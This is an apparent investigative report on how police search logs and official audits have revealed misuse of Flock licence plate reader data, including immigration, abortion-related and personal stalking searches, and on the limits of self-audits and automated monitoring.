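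Researchers and reporters get the logs by filing public records requests. Every agency that a search covers gets a copy of the entry, so one department's log can show searches from across the country. Activists obtained the Danville, Illinois, police log, and 404 Media used it to reveal immigration searches by departments in many states, according to The Barbed Wire (2025). The residents of Joplin, Missouri, who exposed a local officer found his searches in logs released in Washington State and on the website Have I Been Flocked. When they sorted the data by the number of searches per plate, two plates stood out, according to KSMU's *Joplin residents investigating city's use of Flock Cameras* (2026).

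Other agencies refuse to release anything. The University of Washington researchers sent requests to 48 agencies in their state. The city of Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run the reports, so no records existed. Five other cities argued that a log their police hadn't reviewed wasn't a public record. In California, Monterey County Weekly (2026) got large spreadsheets from five agencies that had recently run network audits. Four others said they had run none, so they had nothing to release, and the police in Monterey and Salinas claimed an exemption.

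Departments have a bad incentive not to check who searches their cameras, because an audit creates a record that the public can request, and without one they can truthfully reply that they have no such report. Monterey County Sheriff Tina Nieto worries that an audit creates a detailed public record that may expose personal information. Her concern is fair because the logs contain plate numbers, but agencies could black those out.

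### Why departments joined the national pool

About 75% of Flock's police customers belonged to National Lookup in August 2025, because only members can search the whole pool. The police chief of SeaTac, Washington, told his city council that the feature lets police follow a suspected crime across state lines, according to Sinclair (2025). EFF wrote in 2025 that Flock also encourages sharing by marketing the network as a "force multiplier" that helps departments close more cases.

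A department joins the pool by ticking one box in a settings menu, and some apparently didn't realize what that would do. Police in Mount Prospect, Illinois, said nobody had told them that other members could then search their data without a separate agreement, according to a letter to Flock from two members of Congress (Office of Rep. Krishnamoorthi, 2025). The department left the pool after learning that a Texas officer had searched its cameras for a woman who had had an abortion.

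### Ten agencies in northern California

*NorCal ALPR Audit Pt. 1*, published in November 2026 by the California privacy group Secure Justice, tested whether ten agencies had followed the state's ban on sharing license plate data with out-of-state and federal agencies. The group requested contracts, policies and logs from nine of the agencies and got the logs of the tenth, Elk Grove, from local activists. Out-of-state or federal agencies had searched the data of nine of the ten.

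| Agency | Out-of-state and federal share of outside searches |
|---|---|
| Napa (one month only) | 0% |
| Grass Valley | 0.0013% |
| Rocklin | 0.85% |
| Placer County Sheriff | 3.1% |
| Oroville | 3.7% |
| Fort Bragg | 4.2% |
| Elk Grove | 16.7% |
| Lakeport | 17.7% |
| Auburn | 29.9% |
| Rohnert Park | 34.6% |

Rohnert Park's log contains 1,924,949 searches by outside agencies. Federal agencies and agencies in other states made 665,365 of them (34.6%), and California agencies made the other 1,259,584.

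In seven of the ten logs, Houston's police department searched more often than any other out-of-state agency. It searched Auburn's data 991,211 times, more than any California agency did. Auburn is a small Californian city, so Houston's police were presumably searching the whole country for cars that were mostly in Texas. EFF has found that agencies commonly search thousands of networks without any reason to think a car has left the region. The figure therefore measures how open Auburn's data was, not how many of Auburn's drivers the Houston police located, which may be very few.

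The low shares also need caution. Grass Valley's is about one search in 77,000, but its log was incomplete, as were those of Fort Bragg and Lakeport. Secure Justice expects the real numbers there to be higher. The number of searches must be higher, but the missing entries could raise or lower the share. Napa has used Flock since 2022. Secure Justice asked for its logs from 2023 through 2025, but Napa released only April 2026. Flock began removing states from National Lookup in June 2025, so a low share in April 2026 is roughly what one would expect and is not evidence about the earlier years.

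It is tempting to add the ten logs together to get a regional total, but the result would be wrong because the same search can appear in several of them. Suppose that three cities release their logs for one day on which officers elsewhere ran only three searches:

| Search | City A's log | City B's log | City C's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas officer searches nationwide | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| California officer searches statewide | 1 | 1 | 1 |
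| Neighboring officer searches City A only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lines in the log | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Adding the logs together gives seven searches instead of three. It also overstates the out-of-state share, because the Texas officer ran one of the three searches (33%) but accounts for three of the seven log lines (43%). Each city's own share is still right for that city, so Secure Justice compares shares and never adds totals. Raw totals would also be hard to compare because the logs cover periods from one month to about 55 months.

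### The Border Patrol in Washington State

Washington's law bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement. The University of Washington researchers compared the logs they received with the sharing settings each agency had chosen. At least eight agencies had shared their cameras directly with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025. The Border Patrol had also searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that had not directly shared them.

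The logs contain thousands of searches by dozens of Border Patrol users between May 9 and August 24, 2025. Some of the stated reasons were crimes, such as money laundering. Others were "immigration", "USBP" (the agency's own initials) or just "targeting".

How the Border Patrol gained access is less clear. After journalists in Colorado found similar searches in August 2025, Flock disclosed a pilot program with the Border Patrol's parent agency. Flock implied that the agency had asked individual departments for access and that many had agreed. 404 Media concluded that the agency could in practice search the same cameras that the national pool covers. The university's researchers couldn't tell whether the ten departments had joined the pool, because the records they received didn't include that setting.

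At least one of them, Renton, had probably agreed to share with the whole pool, perhaps without knowing that a federal agency was in it. Renton's sharing report lists 91 organizations whose cameras its officers could use, but its log records searches across as many as 6,511 networks, and only members of the pool can search that widely.

In its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025), Flock Safety complained of "many mischaracterizations and factual errors" and said the researchers had never contacted the company. Flock had already admitted that it "communicated poorly" about federal access and had mistakenly given out inaccurate information. It put federal users in a separate category and excluded them from nationwide and statewide sharing.

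Narrower sharing seems to have worked. Police in Mount Vernon and Olympia shared only with agencies in Washington, and seven months of their logs show no searches by Border Patrol and none that listed immigration as the reason.

Local police also ran searches on behalf of federal agents. In May 2025, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches and gave "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) as the reason. Each search covered 89 networks, and the researchers found matching entries in the logs of at least ten other agencies. Anyone adding up those logs could have counted the two searches as 20.

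The other published counts of immigration searches overlap in the same way. In the Danville log, 404 Media found about 4,000 nationwide and statewide searches with a possible immigration purpose. RANGE Media's *'Alien.' 'Ice pick-up.' 'immigration violation.'* reports more than 1,000 immigration searches on the cameras of Spokane County, Washington, in the first half of 2025. Over 700 of them had only "ICE" as the reason. S.T.O.P., a group that campaigns against surveillance, reports that police in New York entered reasons such as "Immigration (civil/administrative)" for drivers they didn't suspect of any crime. Some of these searches were lawful where the officer worked but covered cameras in states that forbid them.

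Police can help with immigration enforcement without running a search. In June 2026 EFF described a hot list called "Immigration Violator", which is part of the FBI's database, though only ICE can add entries to it. The list includes plates linked to warrants that ICE issues without a judge. A department has to tick a box to use it. Alerts go to the department, not ICE, but the department may pass them on.

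EFF couldn't tell from search logs which departments had ticked the box, so it requested their settings. Thirteen had answered by then. Police in Sparks, Nevada, had the list switched on, although their public web page lists immigration enforcement as a prohibited use.

### The search for a woman in Texas

On May 9, 2025, an officer at the Johnson County Sheriff's Office in Texas searched 6,809 networks with more than 83,000 cameras. The stated reason was "had an abortion, search for female". The search covered cameras in Illinois and Washington, where abortion is legal. It appears in the logs of other agencies, including the police in Prosser, Washington.

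The sheriff and Flock Safety described the case as a missing-person search. The company said the woman's family feared she was hurt after she ended her pregnancy herself and ran away, and that deputies searched nationwide to find her as quickly as possible. She turned up safe in Dallas a couple of days later. The company said she was never under criminal investigation or charged.

Nobody charged her, but later evidence casts doubt on the rest of that account. According to the University of Washington researchers, reporting in October 2025 showed that law enforcement had considered criminal charges. *Documented Misuse*, a page on an anonymous anti-Flock website, gives more detail from incident reports and affidavits that EFF obtained. According to the page, the sheriff's office had opened a death investigation and, on the day of the search, asked the district attorney about charges, who advised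 that Texas law didn't allow any.

The family's fear may have been real, and deputies could have been worried about the woman while also investigating her. The log entry doesn't show which mattered more. Although it was unusually explicit, only the case file showed that the police had considered charges.

Flock said it then audited all searches of its plate readers and found "not a single credible case" of police using them to locate vulnerable women seeking healthcare. If the audit relied on the reasons officers entered, it could have found only those who stated their purpose as openly as the officer in Johnson County did. EFF pointed out that a sheriff who wants to avoid bad publicity can type "missing person" instead.

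### Protesters, Romani people and schoolchildren

EFF has published the largest studies of search logs. To study protests, it collected records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with demonstrations, including the "No Kings" marches against the Trump administration. The police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38. Often the only reason logged for a search was "protest".

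Even 1,000 such searches would be less than 0.01% of the total, but EFF could count only those in which officers mentioned a protest. Some of the searches were meant to protect demonstrators. In Wichita, Kansas, an officer ran 22 searches after a tip that someone planned to cause harm during protests. Others are harder to defend, such as one in which police in Tempe, Arizona, looked across 425 networks for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period. They gave the reason as "ATL No Kings Protest" ("ATL" means attempt to locate). Such a search returns bystanders' cars as well as the one the police want.

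Several agencies looked for members of Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights group that investigates factory farms. The California Highway Patrol logged dozens of searches for a "DXE Operation" on a single day in May 2025.

EFF also says the Border Patrol targeted people who objected to its tactics. EFF's clearest example is a motorist who raised his middle finger at vehicles carrying detainees, then allegedly pulled in front of one and slowed down, forcing it to brake hard. The agent who searched for his plate listed assault on an agent as the reason, and the man later faced federal charges. If the allegation is true, the search was part of an ordinary criminal investigation.

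In a second study, EFF found that more than 80 agencies had run hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025 using the word "roma" or a slur for Romani people, often without naming a crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, ran six such searches with Flock's tool for finding vehicles that travel together. The searches ran through thousands of other departments' systems, and EFF found no sign that any of those departments had objected.

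EFF asked some of the departments to explain. Palos Heights, Illinois, said that its two dozen searches all concerned one suspected contracting fraud, and admitted that the language was inappropriate. Irvine, California, said its searches were about a series of organized thefts. The police in Fairfax County, Virginia, who had run more than 150, defended the wording, saying the terms were already attached to case files from other agencies. EFF calls the searches racist by definition. The wording was certainly racist, but the replies suggest that at least some of the searches began with a real crime. The logs don't show whether the police suspected particular people because they were Romani, which is a more serious question. EFF had to remove one agency from its list because the word turned out to be a person's name.

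The third study, published in May 2026, covers much more ordinary uses. School police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils lived in the district, according to EFF. That was more than half of all their searches, and some covered over 5,800 networks. The school district defended the practice, saying families lie about their addresses because the district is popular. Several other agencies logged searches for employment checks, and 26 agencies had used the cameras for noise complaints.

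None of this is necessarily illegal, since few laws limit what police may search for. But departments usually justify the cameras to city councils by citing stolen cars and violent crime, and a family driving to a clinic or a church has little reason to expect that the school police can look up the trip.

### How little officers write

Most of these findings depend on officers giving a specific reason for a search, and many don't. EFF classed about 20% of the searches in its protest study as vague, with reasons such as "investigation", "suspect" or "query". Dave Maass, EFF's director of investigations, described another nationwide log of 11.4 million searches over six months. In 14.5% of them (about 1.65 million), the only reason given was "investigation", and in 22,743 it was just dots, according to Wisconsin Examiner's *Waukesha Sheriff's Flock Cameras Raise Questions* (2025).

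The sheriff's department in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, used "investigation" or a variant of it more than 6,700 times in 19 months, and the single letter "f" 806 times. A spokesperson said the odder terms belonged to investigations, some still active, and declined to explain them. He also said policy forbids any use outside criminal investigations, but the log includes 62 searches related to evictions. He said deputies wanted to know whether tenants were still in the area before carrying out a court order, which is a sensible safety precaution but not a criminal investigation.

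Tsui (2026) reports in *Cops Are Looking Stuff Up On Flock And Putting 'LMAO,' 'WEIRD KID,'* that officers elsewhere have typed "LMAO", "WEIRD KID" and "sexy" when searching Flock. RANGE Media found that an officer in Mississippi ran 11 searches for some version of "bad guy" and entered "NA" as the case number.

In Joplin, one officer made almost a quarter of the police department's searches in 2025. The local blogger rturner229 (2026) wrote in *Joplin Police Department's Flock license reader problem is worse than you think* that 395 searches of a single plate were labeled "investigation", but according to a later account, all of the officer's searches were labeled as tests. An auditor would have had little to check with either label. The clearer warning was the number of searches, which anyone could have seen by sorting the log.

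A case number is more useful than a one-word reason because a supervisor can look up the file. San Diego's police worked with Flock to add a separate field for case numbers, which the company then introduced nationwide, according to the San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025). But many officers left the field empty while it was optional. The sheriff's office in Yavapai County, Arizona, searched the Prescott police's cameras 271 times and gave a case number for 182 of those searches, about two thirds, The Journal reported. An empty field doesn't prove there was no case. The whole column was blank in Waukesha's released log, although the department says deputies must document their use of Flock in their reports.

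Few departments could check every outside search, even if the reasons given were better. *Flock data from Kansas City, Kansas, got searched 1 million times* (Zeff, 2026) reports a million searches of the city's camera data in six months, which is about 5,500 a day.

### False reasons and missing records

Even a case number can be misleading because, as EFF has pointed out, an officer can enter one from a real case to justify an unrelated search. Only someone who compares the plate with the case file would notice. Officers also sometimes mislabel legitimate searches. The police chief in Davidson, North Carolina, told EFF that a search labeled "Employment Background" concerned a possible violation of a protective order, and blamed his investigator's "poor choice of words".

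A search log shows that an officer ran a search for another agency only if the officer mentions that agency. In June 2025, agents from Homeland Security Investigations (a branch of ICE) and other agencies emailed groups of police officers to ask for Flock searches, and officers in several western Washington departments ran them, according to the blog DivestSPD. If those officers had typed only "investigation", the searches would have looked like ordinary local ones in the log. San Francisco police have found searches of this kind on their own cameras, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*.

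Even when officers name the other agency, a keyword search can miss it. Local News Matters reported that The Ark, a newspaper in Tiburon, California, reviewed the town's logs for May through August and found nine California agencies that had run searches involving federal bodies such as the Drug Enforcement Administration. The police then ran their own keyword check and missed many of the agencies the newspaper had found.

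Released logs also have gaps. Some agencies release only one month of records, as Napa did, and others black out names or case numbers. Have I Been Flocked's *Data update* (2026) reports that the log from Dunwoody, Georgia, has no column for search reasons. The same search can also appear more than once, which van Pelt warns about in *Secret Searches* for readers who look up their own plates.

Flock has since removed officers' names and plate numbers from the Network Audit, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*. The change addresses Sheriff Nieto's concern by protecting drivers whose plates would otherwise become public. It also means Joplin residents could no longer find their officer in a log from Washington State.

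## Official audits of who searched the data

Reporters and activists can study only the log entries that agencies release. Official auditors can also examine sharing settings, contracts and lists of accounts, and they can question the people who ran the searches. Public bodies in California and Illinois have done this since 2020. Some found hundreds of thousands of searches that should have been impossible, but most of these bodies couldn't determine what the searchers had learned.

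### California's 2020 audit

The California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020) is the benchmark for later audits. The auditor's staff looked closely at the Fresno and Los Angeles police and the Marin and Sacramento county sheriff's offices. They also surveyed 391 police and sheriff's departments, 230 of which used plate readers. Vigilant was then the most common supplier, and three of the four agencies used it. Los Angeles stored its data on its own servers.

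Since 2016, state law had required a written policy on who may use the data and how the agency monitors and shares it. None of the four agencies had a complete policy, and Los Angeles had no policy. None had audited its users' searches either. Officials in Fresno and Marin said they hadn't known that the law required it, and an officer who had run Sacramento's system said her predecessor never told her it was necessary.

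Los Angeles put the search software on every computer it issued, whatever the employee's job, and about 13,000 people had access. None of the four agencies required a supervisor to approve a new account. In Marin, a man who had resigned still had a working account two months later, when the auditor's staff pointed it out. He could have logged in from any internet-connected device. Vigilant offered multi-factor authentication, but none of the three agencies that used its system had turned it on.

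Those three agencies also shared their data widely. Sacramento had approved sharing with 1,119 outside organizations, Fresno with 982 and Marin with 554. All three lists included the "Missouri Police Chiefs Association", a professional body with no right to the data, and none of the agencies could explain why. Vigilant said that Missouri's highway patrol was using the account. The auditor criticized the agencies for sharing data without checking who was asking for it, but did not call sharing with other states illegal, though California's attorney general now does.

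A software change also made Marin's list misleading. In 2014 the sheriff's office agreed to share data with three ICE offices. A later administrator saw no ICE offices on the list in December 2018, but he saw three when he checked again in August 2019 at the auditor's request. Vigilant had previously hidden organizations without a current account, but by then it had begun to display them. The ICE offices couldn't search Marin's data while their accounts were inactive, but they would have regained access automatically if they had renewed. Marin has since removed them.

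Most of the agencies kept images for much longer than their investigators seemed to need. Fresno, Marin and Sacramento kept images for one or two years, but when their users gave a date range, 84% to 92% of the searches were for images less than six months old. Los Angeles was an exception. It kept images for at least five years, and half of its searches were for images more than a year old.

The auditor's staff searched internal affairs records back to January 2016 and found no case of plate-reader misuse at any of the four agencies. They did not treat this as proof that none had occurred, because nobody had been auditing the searches. In Sacramento, users left both the reason and the case number blank in 66% of searches, so there would have been little to audit.

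The agencies acted on some of the recommendations. Fresno completed its first audit in June 2021, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 14 Responses*. The auditor had asked Marin to decide which sharing was appropriate. Marin reviewed its sharing but continued to share with an organization listed as "California Border Patrol", citing a death penalty case with several fugitives. It also kept sharing with the Honolulu police because there are daily direct flights from California, although few cars are taken from California to Honolulu. The California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 31 Responses* nevertheless rates this recommendation "Fully Implemented".

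### What had changed by 2026

The San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury's *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026) covers 17 agencies south of San Francisco, with nearly 600 cameras, almost all from Flock. A civil grand jury is a panel of residents that investigates local government. The jurors requested each agency's policies, contracts and audit reports, interviewed police and Flock representatives, and loaded some of the larger search logs into a database.

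As of December 2025, the jurors found no agency sharing data outside California. This was the main improvement, and they credited it mostly to Flock, which had removed the option. Otherwise, the jury wrote, the agencies had "many of the same operational deficiencies" that the State Auditor had found elsewhere in 2020. The jurors rated the audits strong at seven agencies, partial at four and weak at two. The other four agencies gave the jury no audit reports, though they may have had some. Only one of the 14 contracts that the jury saw required Flock to follow California's plate-reader law.

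Within the state, Woodside shared data with three other agencies, while several of its neighbors shared with more than 300. Many also shared with the security departments of two private universities, although the law allows sharing only with public agencies. The jury couldn't establish whether the two departments qualified.

A week later, Flock published *Independent Grand Jury Report Highlights Flock's Commitment to Responsible ALPR* (2026). The jury praised Flock's new safeguards but warned that they depend on police departments to use them.

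The finding on out-of-state sharing is good news but limited. The jurors looked mainly at which agencies had direct access to the data. They didn't investigate four Axon cameras in Pacifica or other companies' systems that combine plate data with other surveillance and can pass it across state lines. They also acknowledged that they had no reliable way to detect searches run on someone else's behalf.

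### Wrong settings and hidden errors

Four California agencies have counted the improper searches of their own data. The causes were quite different.

| Agency | Improper searches | Period | How they happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain View police | About 600,000 | About 17 months, to January 2026 | Statewide search was on without the city's approval |
| Ventura County Sheriff | Just over 364,000 | February 19 to March 19, 2025 | Nationwide search came back on, and nobody knows how |
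| San Francisco police | 299 | About a year | Analysts with access searched for agencies without it |
| Redwood City police | 99 | April 2023 to May 2026 | Flock had misclassified outside agencies (96) or was demonstrating its product (3) |

According to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), the vendor, Flock, turned on nationwide search for the city's first camera in 2024 without the police department's permission or knowledge. Between August and November 2024, several federal agencies searched the camera's data, including offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and an Air Force base in Virginia. Flock had kept no records from those months that could show whether the agencies received any plate information.

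The second problem was larger but legally less serious. The city's policy required its police to approve each California agency before that agency could search the data, but the statewide search setting was on for 29 of the 30 cameras. It had been on since the program began, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026). The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), an oversight body in a nearby city, reported that more than 250 agencies used it. State law permits sharing between California agencies, so these searches broke the city's policy but not necessarily the law.

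The city called this "a system failure on Flock Safety's part". But Flock Safety (2026) wrote in an email to the Palo Alto police that customers can see their sharing settings at all times. If that was true in Mountain View, the police overlooked the setting for 17 months, regardless of who had turned it on. The police chief shut off all 30 cameras on February 2, 2026, and the city council voted unanimously to end the contract three weeks later.

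In Ventura County, the sheriff had turned off National Lookup in June 2023 to comply with state law. After hearing about other agencies' problems, his office checked its log in February 2026 and found that agencies outside California had been able to search its data for a month in 2025. In 299 of the searches, the stated reason referred to immigration enforcement. According to the Ventura County Sheriff's Office's *Flock Safety Automated License Plate Readers and Data Security* (2026), Flock said that one of the sheriff's administrators, a Flock employee or a software bug could have turned the feature on. The sheriff's internal investigation ruled out the administrators. Flock couldn't tell which of the other two was responsible because its system had not recorded enough about changes to settings.

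According to the grand jury, Flock turned nationwide sharing off by default for California agencies in February 2025 and removed it permanently in March. Ventura's data became searchable that February, and the access ended when Flock removed the feature. This timing makes a mistake during Flock's changes seem more likely than a change by the sheriff's staff, though nobody has proved it. In *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* (2026), Flock Safety accepts "full accountability" for such cases and promises a permanent record of every change to a sharing setting, which should let auditors determine the cause of any future case.

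Redwood City's error was harder to find because the police department's settings looked correct. The police had told Flock to allow only California law enforcement to search the data, but Flock had wrongly classified some other agencies as Californian. Flock blamed 64 of the searches on a "backend caching error", a fault in data that its servers had stored temporarily.

The department checked its searches this way until a local news site, the Pulse, asked about several suspicious ones on May 6, 2026. Police Chief Kristina Bell defended each one and said the next day that the city had seen no evidence of unauthorized access. She then ordered a review of the entire log, and her staff built a tool to analyze it. The Almanac (2026) reported that the review found 99 improper searches among 10,192,450 records, or about one in 103,000. Bell announced the result on August 12, nine days after the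 grand jury published its report, which rated Redwood City's audits "strong".

El Cerrito's police also found that federal and out-of-state agencies had searched their data, but that no immigration agencies had. The department apologized and said it was satisfied with Flock's new safeguards (El Cerrito Police Department, 2026).

### Border agents in Illinois

The Texas sheriff's search for a woman who had had an abortion prompted the Illinois audit, according to Capitol News Illinois. Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias, whose office had initiated the state's law on sharing plate data, began the audit in June 2025 and sampled 12 local police agencies. In August, his office announced that US Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, had gained access to Illinois cameras.

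The access came through Flock's pilot program with the border agency. Giannoulias's office said Flock's leadership had been unaware of the pilot, according to Wednesday Journal's *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025). Chief executive Garrett Langley acknowledged that the company had not created "distinct permissions and protocols" in its system. Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law* reported that Giannoulias ordered Flock to cut off the border agency. Flock also paused its federal pilots nationwide.

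The audit had a large effect even though it checked only 12 agencies. It established that border agents had access to Flock data, but not how many of the hundreds of Illinois departments that use Flock were affected.

Flock Safety had started its own check in May. It reported that it had cut off 47 agencies' access to Illinois data because they promised to follow the state's law but then ran several searches for forbidden reasons. The check relied on the reasons officers typed, so it would have missed an agency whose officers wrote only "investigation". Under Flock's stated rule, an agency with a single forbidden search would also have kept its access.

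A few weeks later, Giannoulias found a similar problem in a competitor's system. Police in Forest Park, a Chicago suburb, were sharing plate data with the border agency through Motorola, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*. His office told Motorola to work with the department to shut off the sharing.

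### Searches for agencies without access

In May 2026, a routine audit in San Francisco found that someone at the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which helps police agencies share information, had been running improper searches of the city's police cameras on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies. The police department had given the center access to the cameras, and the settings were as the department intended.

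Analysts from a second organization, the Western States Information Network, ran the searches using the center's access. The network said the analysts hadn't known that California law forbids such sharing, according to the minutes of the San Francisco Police Commission (2026). Police Chief Derrick Lew cut off both organizations' access.

The police said the 299 searches made up 0.005% of all searches in about a year, which implies a total of roughly six million. The true number of improper searches could be higher, because the police could identify only those whose entries mentioned the requesting agencies.

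Each search also covered between 531 and 763 other agencies, Local News Matters reported. Those agencies had the same evidence in their own logs. Flock spokesperson Paris Lewbel told KTVU that the discovery was "how accountability is designed to work". The logs did reveal the searches in San Francisco, but only after the searches had gone on for about a year.

Police said that none of the searches mentioned immigration enforcement or reproductive rights, and that neither ICE nor the Department of Homeland Security was among the agencies identified. These findings are based on the log's record of who asked for the data and why, so they can't rule out that a recipient passed the data on.

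An earlier problem in San Francisco was far larger. *Feds ‘improperly’ accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026) cites a San Francisco Standard report that out-of-state agencies searched the city's data 1.6 million times between 2024 and 2025. Flock has since stopped those agencies from searching the data directly. The drop from 1.6 million to 299 is probably a real improvement, but an audit is much less likely to catch a search run on an outside agency's behalf than one the agency runs under its own name.

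Police in Chico, a city in northern California, reported that federal immigration authorities had used the city's plate readers as recently as the summer of 2026, according to American Community Media's *Chico PD Confirms ICE Access, Data Loss in New Report* (2026). The department published its 19-page report on September 18 and also confirmed that it had lost data. San Francisco and El Cerrito had found no searches by immigration agencies, but Chico's case suggests that their results may not be typical of the state.

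### What a town can check

Bluffton, South Carolina, supervises its officers better than many places do. Civilians audit the officers' searches every quarter, and software alerts supervisors to unusual activity. The town has about 50 plate readers, and its police credit them with helping to resolve 52 incidents, 38 of which ended in an arrest.

DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026) points out that these checks cover only local accounts. The site, which campaigns against the cameras, has no count of outside searches in Bluffton, so it uses the log of a rural county in North Carolina, which records 6,389,309 searches by 4,129 agencies in five months. At one minute per search, a reviewer would need about 700 hours to check a single day's searches, which average about 42,000.

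A town has some visibility into this activity, although the site claims it has none. It could review a small sample of the outside searches in its Network Audit or look for agencies that search unusually often. Redwood City's staff examined about 10 million records with a tool they built, but they were looking for agencies that shouldn't have had access at all. That is much easier than judging whether a permitted agency had a good reason to search.

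A reviewer would need the other department's case file to judge the reason for its search. The grand jury noted that case numbers are useful for checking a department's own searches but not those of outsiders, because California's police agencies have no common case system. It also analyzed all the 2025 searches by California agencies in one department's log, and in 13.1% of them the only reason given was "Investigation".

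A city can discipline only its own officers. The San Francisco Police Department's *ALPR Data Searches*, a notice to staff, warns that officers who can't justify a search may lose their access. The analysts who ran the 299 improper searches worked for other organizations, so the department could only cut off those organizations' access.

### Self-audits and independent audits

Most of the numbers come from police departments that examined themselves. These departments are well placed to find misuse because they have the complete log and can open their own case files, but they also have a reason not to look closely. San Francisco made its discovery through a routine audit, while Redwood City made its discovery after a reporter's questions and Ventura after news from other agencies. Mountain View says its police began their audit on their own initiative, but acknowledges that there was press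 coverage and a records request from the Mountain View Voice at the time.

A department that investigates its own settings has a motive to blame the vendor. In Ventura, the sheriff's office cleared its own administrators, a conclusion that may well be right but that no outsider has confirmed. The State Auditor found a more basic conflict of interest in Fresno and Marin, where the employees who had begun to check searches also used the system.

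Independent auditors have less reason to protect a department and can compare several at once. The State Auditor learned through such a comparison that three agencies had approved the same unexplained organization in Missouri. But the State Auditor and the grand jury mostly judged whether agencies had proper rules and checks, not whether particular searches were justified. The grand jury's "strong" rating for Redwood City shows the weakness of this approach, since an agency can have good audit reports and still miss an error in the vendor's system.

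Neither kind of audit has shown what the improper searches returned. Ventura, San Francisco and Redwood City all admitted they couldn't tell whether the searches had returned any images. "We don't know what was actually disseminated," Lew said, according to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026). Flock told Redwood City that it was "highly unlikely" that anyone had received the city's images. That is plausible for 99 searches, which may all have concerned cars that had never been there. The same claim would be harder to believe for Ventura's 364,000 searches. If one in 10,000 of those had found a car, outside agencies would have learned the locations of about 36 vehicles.

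A congressional inquiry could obtain records that local auditors don't have. In August 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, asked Flock for a list of "any known or suspected misuse" since 2021. He also asked for documents on police access, accuracy, security, contracts and investors, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A complete list would show whether the company knew of more than the 15 incidents it had acknowledged.

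Flock said it would respond directly to Hawley's questions. His letter was a request, and he had not issued a subpoena when Axios reported it. He would need the subcommittee's Democratic leadership to agree before he could issue one. Axios considered that possible because members of both parties have raised concerns about the cameras.

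## What happened when searches were monitored automatically

All of these audits depended on someone deciding to look through a log. In April 2026 Flock launched Audit Assistance, which monitors a police department's searches continuously. Some departments found misuse almost as soon as they switched it on, so the results from its first months roughly indicate how much misuse ordinary supervision had missed.

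### What the software looks for

Flock Safety's Audit Assistance tool identifies search patterns outside an agency's typical usage, according to Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance, Its Latest Trust & Compliance Tool* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that examples include repeated searches for one vehicle and searches by off-duty officers. *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras* (Kantra, 2026) also lists searches for one plate under several case numbers. An officer with a real case would normally enter the same number each time.

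Flock won't publish the exact criteria because it says doing so would help officers avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, but without the criteria, outsiders can't tell how many searches trigger an alert. The software should easily spot an officer who looks up one plate a thousand times, but it may well miss someone like the officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, whom prosecutors accuse of only five searches.

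Comparing searches with an agency's typical usage could also miss misuse that is common there, such as officers looking up their friends. Flock hasn't explained whether the software corrects for this.

The alerts appear in the Flock software, where the agency's administrators decide what to do about them. In some towns the administrator is the police chief, and some chiefs have misused the system. In The Washington Post's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said he hoped mayors and city managers would push for regular audits or supervision by outside police, but Flock can't make them do so.

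The tool is free, but most departments didn't turn it on while it was optional. In early August 2026 a Flock spokesman said roughly one agency in four had turned it on. Nine days later the company put the share at about a third of its 7,000 agencies, or some 2,300, though part of the increase may be due to rounding.

### The cases credited to the tool

The first case came from Albany, Georgia, where police asked the Georgia Bureau of Investigation for help on June 25 after an internal audit. On July 6, state agents arrested five officers, all of whom the department had fired. They face a total of 21 counts of misusing license plate data, from one to 11 each, according to the bureau's *GBI Arrests Five Former Albany Police Department Officers for Misuse* (2026). That statement doesn't mention Audit Assistance, but Flock Safety's *Flock's Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse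 in Albany, Georgia* (2026) credits the tool and calls the case the "first publicly confirmed instance" of it helping to identify police misconduct.

The evidence is better in Bibb County, Georgia, because the sheriff's office itself said that "Flock's internal auditing algorithm" had flagged three searches. By August 2026, three deputies had been arrested on charges that included stalking, and all three had resigned. The sheriff's office described the cases as separate incidents, each involving someone the deputy had a personal relationship with. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the people allegedly tracked knew about it. If they didn't, they couldn't have reported the searches that the software flagged.

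The police in Shively, Kentucky, switched on the monitoring tool on a Monday and arrested one of their officers the next day. The tool had immediately flagged about 1,200 searches for one plate and more than 800 for another, both connected to the mother of his child. WDRB (2026) reported a total of 2,048 searches since January 1, including 241 from April 17 to May 6, or about 12 a day. The officer had given a drug or narcotics investigation as the reason. He has pleaded not guilty.

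The department could have found those searches without AI. Sorting the log by plate, as residents of Joplin, Missouri, did, would almost certainly have put the two plates at the top. Shively's rules already required an audit every 90 days, but WDRB reported that the department admitted it had not followed them. The software's main advantage was that nobody had to remember to run it.

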